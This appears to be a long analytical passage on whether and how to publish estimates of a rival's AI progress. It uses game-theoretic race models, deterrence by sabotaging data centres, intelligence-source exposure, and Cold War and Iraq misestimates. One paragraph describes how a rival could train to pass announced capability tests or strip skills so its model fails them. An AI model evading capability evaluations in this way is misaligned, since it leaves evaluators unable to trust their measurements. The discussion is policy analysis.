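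These cases illustrate the model's logic but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. South Africa's secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country. Sputnik was a demonstration that anyone with a radio could confirm, so it probably had a stronger effect than a published estimate would have.

Nobody has measured m for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confidently people predict progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the bomb would take, and it greatly increased spending. AI developers now expect rapid gains and forecasters extrapolate doubling times, which suggests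 a fairly decisive race in which disclosure is risky. But a Chinese company that can copy an American advance within months loses less by coming second, which lowers e and makes disclosure safer.

The basic model also includes only the winner's risks. In an extended version, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, and the overall risk rises whether or not capabilities are public. This version fits AI better, since developers on both sides test and release models throughout the race.

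### Private information as a cause of war

These models measure the risk of an accident, but rivals may also fight. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, both sides would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. One reason they fail to reach one is that each side has private information about its own strength.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. State A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and won't settle for less. State B thinks A's chance is only 50 percent. B therefore expects 40 from fighting and won't give A more than 60, so no settlement satisfies both. If reliable evidence convinced both that A had a 65 percent chance, A would accept anything above 55 and B would concede up to 75.

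The two states can't solve this by telling each other how strong they are, because each gets a better deal by exaggerating. Evidence that both sides can check, such as CAISI's public tests of open-weight models, is more useful than a politician's remark that his country is winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in models of ordinary arms races, better information about a rival tends to reduce the risk of war. They doubt that such models fit a race for a powerful new technology, because the winner may gain so much that little is left to bargain over. That is a good reason not to treat the whole AI race as a negotiation. But the United States and China still bargain over narrower matters, such as chip exports and the AI dialogue they agreed to in 2026, and differing beliefs about who is ahead could prevent agreement on them.

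### A rival close to a decisive capability

Another of Fearon's causes of war is that a state growing stronger can't reliably promise not to use its strength later. Better information doesn't remove this problem, but a published forecast of when a rival will reach an AI capability is directly relevant to it.

Take another invented example, in which the disputed prize is worth 100 in each of two years and a war in the first year would settle both. The leader would win 70 percent of the time, so it expects 140 − 10 = 130 from fighting now. If the rival gains a decisive capability before the second year, the leader's chance of winning falls to 20 percent, and the rival then needs to offer it only 20 − 10 = 10. Otherwise the leader can still get at least 60. Suppose the rival tries to prevent a war by giving up the whole prize in the first year. If p is the probability that it gains the capability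 in time, the leader can expect peace to be worth

100 + 10p + 60(1 − p) = 160 − 50p.

The leader does better by attacking if p is above 60 percent. Raising the forecast from 50 to 70 percent, with nothing else changed, would therefore make war look better than peace. Real decisions are much less tidy, but a 20-point error in an arrival forecast could matter a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by the political scientists Bas and Coe, who modelled a strong state watching a weaker one arm. The estimated time until the weaker state finished its programme predicted preventive war better than the programme's existence did.

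In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed basing deterrence on this incentive to attack. They argued that if a state tried to gain sole control of a vastly more capable AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly disrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, striking its data centres. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them away from cities.

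Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage depends heavily on estimates of its progress. A government can detect a missile launch within minutes, but it has to judge whether a training run is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial project. If it overestimates the rival's progress, it might attack a harmless project, and if it underestimates that progress, its threat comes too late. More transparent data centres would reduce both errors, though they would also make it easier for an attacker to choose targets.

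Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without forecasting when it will arrive, and considers what governments should do. He recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier models pass, and running an exercise to explore when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it.

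According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes said at an online event that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify measures ranging from espionage and cyber sabotage to bombing data centres. Stokes thinks sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but calls bombing the most dangerous option.

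A good argument for setting the standard of evidence for an attack early is that officials in a crisis may accept weak intelligence because waiting seems riskier. But the standard would have to be very demanding. Analysts would need to show that China was close to a defined capability, that it would use that capability to dominate others, and that an attack would delay China long enough to matter. Neither the US intelligence agencies' public statement about China's 2030 goal nor CAISI's measured lag establishes any of these.

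CNAS's own findings give reasons to doubt that intelligence could meet the standard. AGI is the central goal in Silicon Valley but not, at least yet, in China's AI community. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into economic or military power, and might fail. AGI's arrival might also be neither sudden nor observable.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centres. These are the critics' best points, because CNAS concedes that AGI may be hard to observe and because China could make the same calculation about an American lead. TechRadar misreads the report, however, as suggesting that AGI is inevitable. Azernews cites the website Futurism, which calls AGI a fantasy that could be used to justify preparing for war. That is less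 persuasive, since governments often plan for events that may never happen. CNAS (2025) was more modest in an earlier commentary, which urged humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons. It took Stokes's remarks about working back from science to policy as an admission that the report was meant to influence the US government. The newspaper has an obvious interest in discrediting the report, but its response shows that publishing a debate about what would justify an attack can increase suspicion.

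In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that there is less to gain from attacking it or from reaching AGI first. Suppose that in the example above, resilience raised the leader's chance of winning after the rival's breakthrough from 20 to 50 percent. Peace would then be worth 160 − 20p, which is at least 140 for any forecast, compared with 130 for attacking. A resilient country therefore has less need for accurate estimates of its rival, but it has to build that resilience before it knows whether it will need it.

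### "Close", "far behind" and "we do not know"

In a decisive race, a published estimate that a rival is close is the one most likely to make the leader cut safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which players who fear coming second deploy early, however large the possible catastrophe. Waiting wouldn't protect them from a rival's mistakes, because everyone would share the damage.

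The same message could also help slow a race. If neither side can expect to win by much, each gives up less by making an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue a certain technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a bargain can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is, so negotiators would need a good estimate of the gap.

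A close rival isn't necessarily racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do, and points out that the case for racing assumes someone else is racing or soon will be. Benchmark scores can't show whether that assumption is true. For example, a Chinese company may be only a few months behind because it wants to sell a cheaper coding assistant.

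Telling people that a rival is far behind gives the leader room to be careful. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If so, an estimated lead of eight months lets them slow down four times as much as an estimated lead of two. But the rival also reads the estimate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an early version of *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. A hostile state that is far behind may take desperate risks to catch up, or turn to sabotage because it no longer expects to win. When the United States believed it was behind in missiles in the late 1950s, it built them rapidly.

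"We do not know" may not be the safest message to publish. Complete ignorance was the safest case in Armstrong's model, but there the teams did not know their own capabilities either. In a real race, each side would know its own position and guess at the other's, perhaps by assuming the worst. During the Second World War, the United States did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

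Governments can also read the same uncertainty differently. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to the other. If an American agency honestly admits that it can't see China's unreleased models, Beijing could use the admission as a pretext for more spying. Researchers disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. The papers behind Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) differ on whether the greatest danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

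Admitting ignorance can still prevent a mistake. In the two-year example, the leader attacks if it trusts a forecast of 70 percent, but has no such reason to attack if it accepts that the evidence is too poor for a forecast. An honest range, such as "three to nine months behind, and a new flagship model would narrow this", would often be better than either. It leaves readers less to guess than "we do not know" and claims less precision than a single figure.

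### How race rhetoric adds to an estimate

Officials and commentators often pair an estimate of the lag with a claim about the stakes, as David Sacks did when he said that every month counts. In Armstrong's terms, the lag affects Δ and the claim about stakes affects e. If Δ stays at 0.3 but rhetoric raises e from 0.5 to 1, the chance of a disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. Even an accurate estimate can therefore make a race more dangerous if its publisher also warns about the consequences of losing.

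Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how such claims spread in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Officials became concerned that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas led to the conclusion that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from building AGI first. The top recommendation in the 2024 annual report of a congressional commission on China was a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

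This history makes it plausible that race rhetoric influenced policy, but it can't isolate the effect of a published lag. People who already worried about AGI were taking government jobs at the same time, and ChatGPT would have alarmed officials without any estimate of China's progress. To separate these influences, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same article with a lag of two months, a lag of eight months or a statement that nobody knows the lag, and add a warning about the stakes to half the copies. They could compare how strongly each group supported faster development, safety rules and talks with China. Participants should include officials as well as the public, because officials make the decisions and may already have a firm view of how far behind China is.

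## What a published estimate gives away

A rival can use a published estimate to work out what the estimator has seen, and sometimes who supplied it. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, wanted to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union, but a police raid on the Soviet trade mission in London had turned up little. He and his ministers quoted Soviet telegrams that British codebreakers had deciphered. According to Dylan and Maguire's *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (2022), the government had no other way to prove its charge of espionage. The quotations showed the Soviets that Britain could read their messages, so they switched to ciphers that the codebreakers couldn't break.

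### From a date to a source

Estimates of a rival's AI are rarely as blatant as a quoted telegram, but security officers can still reason backwards from them. Suppose a government announces on 1 June that a foreign developer will finish training its next flagship model in September. (This example is invented.)

The developer's officers first ask whether an outsider could have worked out the date from past releases, job adverts or satellite pictures of a data centre. If not, they list everyone who knew it, perhaps 60 of the company's 1,000 staff. Next they ask when each person found out. If managers moved the date from November to September on 10 May, and the estimate has an information cut-off of 20 May, the officers can rule out anyone who heard of the change after the 20th, which might leave 15 people. Finally they ask how the date could have got out. If the 15 discussed it at only one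 meeting and never wrote it down, somebody there talked or somebody had bugged the room.

Each further release shortens the list of possible sources. If each of three unrelated secrets is known to one employee in five, only about 8 of the 1,000 will know all three (1,000 × 0.2³). According to New Kontinent's *Spy World Wary as Biden Team Keeps Leaking Russia Intel*, a former National Security Council official likewise thought that each new American disclosure on Russia made it more likely that the Kremlin would trace the sources, including human ones. A rival can also try to identify the leaking team by giving each team a slightly different date and waiting to see which one the estimator publishes.

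The probability and confidence attached to an estimate also give clues about its sources. Suppose the government put the chance of a September finish at 55 percent in April and raises it to 90 percent in June, although nothing relevant has become public. The odds have risen from about 1.2:1 to 9:1, so the new evidence must be about seven times as likely if the forecast is right as if it's wrong. Few rumours are such strong evidence, so the rival can infer that someone gained inside access in the spring. If confidence later falls back, the rival may conclude that the government has lost its source.

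Good forecasting practice calls for publishing the cut-off date, the reason for the confidence level and the revision log, but these are what the rival's security officers need to find an informant. A tester can safely explain that a new public test result raised its forecast, but an agency relying on an informant can't give its reason. The agency can widen the window from "September" to "the second half of the year", or wait until more people know the date. Both make the forecast less useful, and widening the window also makes it harder to score. Dylan and Maguire call it a paradox that the better a source's access, the harder it is to use what the source provides.

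Governments sometimes avoid exposing a sensitive source by showing evidence from a less sensitive one. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American ambassador showed photographs from U-2 spy planes to the United Nations. According to War on the Rocks, the public learned only later that the United States and Britain had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence.

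### Tests, spies and business secrets

How much an estimate gives away depends mostly on the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | What the rival can learn | What the estimator risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a released model | Which skills the testers measure | Little, if the held-out questions stay secret |
| Satellite images, job adverts, company accounts | Which public traces outsiders follow | The rival may hide those traces |
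| Informants, intercepted messages, leaked plans | That someone has inside access, and roughly since when | The source, and perhaps a person's freedom or life |
| One company's confidential knowledge of another | Which supplier, customer or former employee knew | Detection methods, customers' trust, a lawsuit |

CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro belongs in the first row. DeepSeek already knew what its model could do. DeepSeek could learn from the report which skills CAISI cares about, but could not identify an informant, because CAISI needed only the published weights.

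Business secrets are easier to overlook because no spy is involved. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, and a developer can see the prompts that customers send to its models. If Anthropic forecast a Chinese company's next release from suspicious traffic on its servers, the forecast might show that company which accounts Anthropic had identified. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge of release plans with them. A forecast that relies on what they say could expose them, as an intelligence estimate can expose a spy, and a company has fewer ways than an intelligence agency to protect them.

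### How a rival might respond

A rival that dislikes what an estimate reveals can hide its progress. It might keep its best model internal, stop publishing research or move training to a site that outsiders don't watch. It could also delay releasing a finished model, for example until the US government has decided whether to let it keep renting chips abroad. Secrecy and delay both hurt a company that needs customers and investors, so a state laboratory can hide its progress more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai can.

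A good arrival forecast names its threshold in advance, so the rival knows what to practise. It can train on similar tasks and pass without having the broader skill, which is easier than developing that skill. It can also remove such tasks from the training data and fail while remaining strong elsewhere. Held-out questions make it harder to pass by training for the test. They help less against deliberate failure, because a model that has lost a skill will also fail a secret test of it. The difference between DeepSeek's own results and CAISI's is not good evidence of either practice, since most of it came from the choice of tests.

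The choice of tests also shows a rival which capabilities the estimator fears. A hostile government might put more money into those capabilities or use them as a bargaining chip, while a company might hold them back to avoid trouble. Moonshot limited the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro about three months after the British and American testers published their cyber results for K3, though nothing public shows that the tests were the reason.

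A rival can also exaggerate, as Nikita Khrushchev did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but as late as 1961 the country had only a handful of launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. American overestimates of the Soviet force made his boasts believable, and he took advantage of this. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and in 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men because missiles could do more of their work.

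Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles lasted until the Americans could count launchers in satellite photographs. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He made this conclusion public but did not describe the photographs.

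Khrushchev gained a few years of influence, but he also helped persuade the Americans to build far more missiles than the Soviets had. Gilpatric's correction exposed Soviet weakness, which historians often count among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

A Chinese boast about an open-weight model wouldn't last nearly as long as Khrushchev's, because outsiders would soon test the model. Boasts about unreleased models are more like his because they are harder to test. An American agency that repeats one without evidence might strengthen China's position in talks on chips or AI safety and frighten American developers into cutting their own precautions.

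### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The American and British disclosures before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are the best argument for publishing secret intelligence. From November 2021, the two governments publicly described the Russian troops gathering around Ukraine. In January and February they added more specific claims, including that Russia planned to install a puppet government in Kyiv and to stage attacks that it would blame on Ukraine.

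*Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes how the White House chose what to release. A team from several agencies picked out secrets whose release would spoil Russia's military plans or propaganda, and intelligence experts decided which ones the government could make public. They refused to reveal sources or methods. *Time* reports that White House staff followed a similar procedure in a later crisis over a Serbian build-up near Kosovo, editing the details to obscure their source.

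The warnings were accurate. Nearly 200,000 Russian troops massed around Ukraine and attacked from several sides, largely as the White House had predicted in December, according to NBC Washington's *US Intel Predicted, Openly Shared Many of Russia's Invasion Plans*. Dylan and Maguire argue that the disclosures also undercut Russia's pretexts for war and made it harder for France and Germany to keep to their earlier positions. The Cipher Brief reports that American officials believe they stopped some false-flag operations, but this is hard to check because Russia may have had other reasons for not carrying them out.

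The disclosures did not stop the invasion. William Burns, the CIA's director, had flown to Moscow in early November 2021 to tell President Putin what the US government knew, and he came home believing that Putin had already decided to attack. When the director of national intelligence briefed NATO's ambassadors that month, several doubted Russia would invade, and the allies asked for more proof. The Americans supplied some but kept back raw intelligence to protect their sources in case it leaked. This made the warning less persuasive, and the French and German governments remained unconvinced. After a month of briefings, the allies agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right.

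The Japan Times (2022) reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, objected to American officials calling an invasion "imminent" because he feared an economic panic. He had to weigh that harm against the value of preparing early.

Intelligence officers worried most about their sources. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022), which criticises the disclosures, cites the former CIA officer Douglas London on how precious such capabilities are. Jones adds that each declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is watching, however carefully officials have vetted it. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether they lost any sources because of the releases. On the whole, the disclosures look justified, because they helped allies prepare for the war that followed.

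An AI forecast would rarely justify the same risk. Commercial satellites could photograph Russia's troops and field hospitals, so outsiders could check much of the invasion warning without seeing any secrets. They would also know within weeks whether Russia had invaded. Outsiders can't test a forecast that a rival will reach an AI capability in three years that soon, and satellite images don't show a rival's progress on algorithms.

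A secret about an invasion date also loses most of its value once the invasion begins. A source inside a long research programme might report for another ten years, so losing that source would do far more harm. Russia also had something to lose from exposure, because it was preparing something that most governments would condemn. Training a better model is lawful, and exposing it might even help the developer attract investors. Disclosing a theft of model weights, or a plan to use a model in an attack, would be more like the 2022 warnings about Russia's invasion.

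### A date for Chinese lasers in orbit

In October 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) forecast in *Challenges to Security in Space* that China may field directed-energy weapons in space by the late 2020s. These weapons use lasers or microwaves to blind or damage satellites. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026) gives the report's release date as 26 October and its information cut-off as July.

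UA.News' *US intelligence forecasts Chinese laser weapons in space* describes this as the first public US government assessment of when China might have such weapons in orbit. DIA had already published dates for ground-based lasers. Defense-Aerospace reported that the 2019 edition of DIA's report expected China to have a laser by 2020 that could counter the sensors of low-orbit satellites. That edition also thought stronger lasers were possible by the mid-to-late 2020s. The 2022 edition repeated the later date, according to FedScoop's *China, Russia may soon field more capable counterspace weapons, DIA says*.

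Beijing can learn little about DIA's sources from an estimate that says "may" and gives a window of several years. DIA may not have needed secret sources. *China, Russia seek weapons to hit US satellites, Pentagon says*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, found that the 2022 edition drew mostly on news accounts and on statements by Chinese and Russian officials. Beijing can still compare the editions, notice that the estimated date for weapons in orbit is new, and ask what DIA saw between 2022 and July 2026.

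The vagueness that protects sources also makes the forecast hard to dispute. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, said she would be very surprised if China deployed such weapons as early as the end of the decade. She and DIA might not disagree much, since DIA's "may" could mean a 10 percent chance. Neither gave a number, and outsiders can't tell whether DIA has evidence that Samson lacks.

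In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, the military commentator Song Zhongping called the assessment a case of "thief crying stop the thief". He argued that Washington wanted to justify its own weapons in orbit and win more money from Congress. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, because the US Air Force secretary had acknowledged six weeks earlier that the United States already had weapons in orbit, but it is irrelevant to whether China is building lasers. Ng reported in *Beijing says US report on Chinese space programme is smokescreen* that Beijing also called the 2019 edition "totally groundless", so a denial gives little information either way.

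DIA's public warning about lasers in orbit may have revealed more about American fears than about the agency's sources. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the China Aerospace Studies Institute, told reporters that American forces depend on satellites far more than China's do. The warning confirms that Washington worries about this weakness, though Chinese planners surely knew of it already.

### Telling defenders how long they have

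Some readers of an estimate need it to protect themselves. British and American cyber agencies already share threat intelligence with private companies, which own much of the infrastructure that attackers target. A hospital or water company would like to know how long it has before anyone can download a model that attacks networks as well as today's best closed models.

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between a leading model's release and an open model catching up. For a rough estimate, suppose the open model is equally likely to catch up at any point in that range, and a hospital group needs five months to replace its vulnerable software.

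| When the hospital group starts work | Average time at risk from the open model |
|---|---|
| On the leading model's release | About 5 days |
| Two months later | 1.5 months |
| When the open model comes out | 5 months |

An early warning is very valuable, and publishing this one exposes no spies because it comes from tests of released models. Attackers can read it too, but they gain little, since they can try the open model themselves as soon as it appears. On this question, the case for publishing is much stronger than the case for secrecy.

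Adding secret evidence to a published estimate would often be a mistake. If an informant reported that the lag would be exactly five months, the hospital group would still have to start replacing its systems at once, so publishing the date would endanger the informant without helping the group. If the informant reported that a rival would release such a model next month, the group might disconnect its most vulnerable systems instead of waiting to replace them. Officials could then tell it what to disconnect and by when, without explaining how they knew.

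False alarms are a more serious risk. Open models may take longer than usual to match the latest jump in cyber ability, and developers may follow Moonshot in withholding it. A hospital that rushed its repairs and saw no attack might ignore the next warning. The repairs would still have some value, because closed models can already find many of the same flaws and criminals may get access to those models.

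Defenders may also need more detail than officials can publish. In mid-November 2021, senior American officials told Ukraine's foreign minister that a large attack was likely, but gave him no specifics when he asked. A software supplier told only that "AI-enabled attacks may increase" would also lack the specifics it needs. It could do much more with a private briefing on which of its products the leading models can already break into.

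## Past estimates that misjudged a rival

Keeping details secret protects a source but also stops readers from seeing how thin the evidence for an estimate is. Governments have declassified enough about four disputes to show what analysts knew, what they told the public and who was right. The Soviet Union had its first atomic bomb almost four years earlier than American analysts expected. Later estimates of Soviet and Iraqi weapons were often far too high.

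### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. They called such long-range estimates "at best educated guesswork". Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their later work made the date more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that a bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but most probable in mid-1953. The analysts repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

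The analysts had little direct evidence, so they based their estimates on the supply of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments also restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The shortage of good ore did hinder the Soviets, but the analysts overestimated how long it would delay them.

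The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached by December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that American reactor started. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The American pace turned out to be a good guide, but the starting date was wrong. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb test came 32 months later.

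The analysts had better evidence from an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month could yield as much as 60 tons of uranium. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors, but they trusted an old geological survey and decided that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to supply them. In fact, the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

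New information also made officials more confident in the wrong date. In a note accompanying the estimate of July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses. It included proof that the Soviets had started a large programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. He added that military planners preferred to be safe, so they assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Even so, the earliest date in the estimate was ten months too late.

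The CIA also thought, as late as July 1950, that the Soviets had gained nothing by spying on the American bomb project. Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

These estimates were secret, so the public first learned of the bomb when Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949. An American weather plane had picked up radioactive dust on 3 September. Burr recounts in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of abnormal contamination over the North Pacific on 9 September. Yet on 20 September the CIA's own analysts produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

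Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only "a few months", but he was counting from the earliest possible date. Senator Brien McMahon then read out the most probable date, which was nearly four years off. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), a memo from the same month, also compared the test with the earliest date. An estimator who publishes two dates without probabilities can later defend whichever came closer.

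The shock contributed to a government paper of April 1950, NSC 68, which called for a huge increase in military spending. Later that year the CIA broke up the office responsible for the estimate. By then, some analysts had made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviets. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated how many bombs the Soviets could make and deliver, and Burr found that its figures were unrealistic. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953.

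### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American analysts suspected a crash programme to build missiles. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the National Intelligence Estimate that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

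| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' projection | Agencies' projection as a multiple of the actual number | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | about 9 times | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 35 to 50 times | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | about 7 to 9 times | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | about 4 to 5 times | 640 |

The multiple fell after mid-1961 because the Soviets did build a large force, only later.

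When the agencies made these projections, they had not identified any ICBM launch sites, so they relied on evidence from factories and counts of test flights. They assumed that one plant was making missiles for the low figures and two for the high figures. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by July 1959, but there had been only 25 by August. The panel concluded that the programme was deliberate rather than a crash effort, and set the limit at 400 to 500 missiles, which could be ready by late 1962.

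That conclusion about the pace was right, but the agencies still thought the Soviets would deploy a missile in large numbers if they were testing it regularly. The Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of these missiles, which were big and cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. The agencies could not have learned of that decision by counting factories or tests.

The Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme but thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, so its figures rose faster. It also had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, since it operated America's bombers and ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, preferred the low figures. Financial interest can't explain everything, though, because the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also chose the high figures up to mid-1961.

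In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a closed hearing that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that someone had changed the method to get a smaller number. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, spent an afternoon trying to persuade them that new evidence had also lowered the estimate.

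*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection by a National Security Agency official, describes how newspapers meanwhile credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By then the agencies disagreed so much that they set out three possible Soviet programmes, A, B and C. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, even the much smaller programme C would let the Soviets devastate the main American cities sometime in 1961, but they couldn't have done that with four launchers.

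As president, Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in the spring of 1961, before better evidence arrived. That June the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. On 6 September, according to a CIA memo that the State Department later published, individual agencies' figures ranged from "a few" to 125. Two weeks later the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which is available from the State Department.

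Mainly because of satellite photographs, the agencies had positively identified launch sites for the first time and had good coverage of more than half of the area where the Soviets were most likely to put them. The Air Force still dissented, with a figure of about 50.

The correction soon leaked. Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, reports that the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, published the reduced figures at the end of September. Officials had been debating whether to tell Khrushchev that they knew his claims about Soviet missiles were false. They worried that he would respond by building missiles faster and would learn how good American intelligence had become.

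### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens who advised the White House, thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet threat. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to let outside experts, as an experiment, see the same secret material as the agency's analysts and write a competing assessment. Three panels covered air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives.

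"Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It had no secret evidence that the CIA lacked, but argued that the CIA's analysts had counted weapons carefully while paying too little attention to Soviet military writing, and had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did.

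Newspapers reported within weeks that experts had accused the CIA of complacency, but the panel's report stayed secret until 1992, so readers couldn't check the accusation. Nitze and Pipes joined the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending and against the SALT II arms treaty.

Several of the panel's specific claims were wrong. It thought the Soviets might have produced 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, an arms-control researcher who studied the declassified report, put the actual number at 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but it found the absence hard to explain and suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. If finding nothing counts as support for a claim, no evidence can count against it. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons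 had hardly grown since 1976, which was hard to reconcile with a race for superiority.

The exercise still had some value, because analysts tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do, and it took outsiders to press the point. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had also shown that official American forecasts in the 1960s usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. After overestimating in 1960, forecasters had become too cautious.

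A Senate subcommittee found in 1978 that nearly all the members chosen for the panel on objectives already held the same hard-line view, which largely settled the result in advance. A second team tests an estimate better if its members disagree with one another as well as with the first team.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wrote it in about three weeks because senators wanted it before voting on whether to authorise war. On 4 October the CIA released an unclassified white paper on the same subject. Officials had started work on the paper months earlier, but its main conclusions closely followed the NIE's, though the wording differed in important places.

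| Judgment | Classified NIE | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: overall | "We judge" that Iraq has continued its weapons programmes, with a reference to the State Department's dissent | The same sentence without "we judge" or the dissent |
| Nuclear: is Iraq rebuilding a programme? | The State Department's intelligence bureau finds no compelling case for a comprehensive effort | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
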